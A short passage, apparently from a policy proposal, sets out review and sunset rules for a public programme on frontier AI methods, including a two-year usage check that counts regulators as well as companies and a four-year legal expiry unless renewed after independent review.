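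After two years, the board would check whether any frontier developer, regulator or testing office was using the programme's methods. If none were, it would shut down the managed projects and keep only the theory grants and the test authority. Counting regulators matters because a check based only on companies' use would favour methods they found convenient. By law, the whole programme would end after four years unless the legislature voted to continue it following a public review by people it had not funded.
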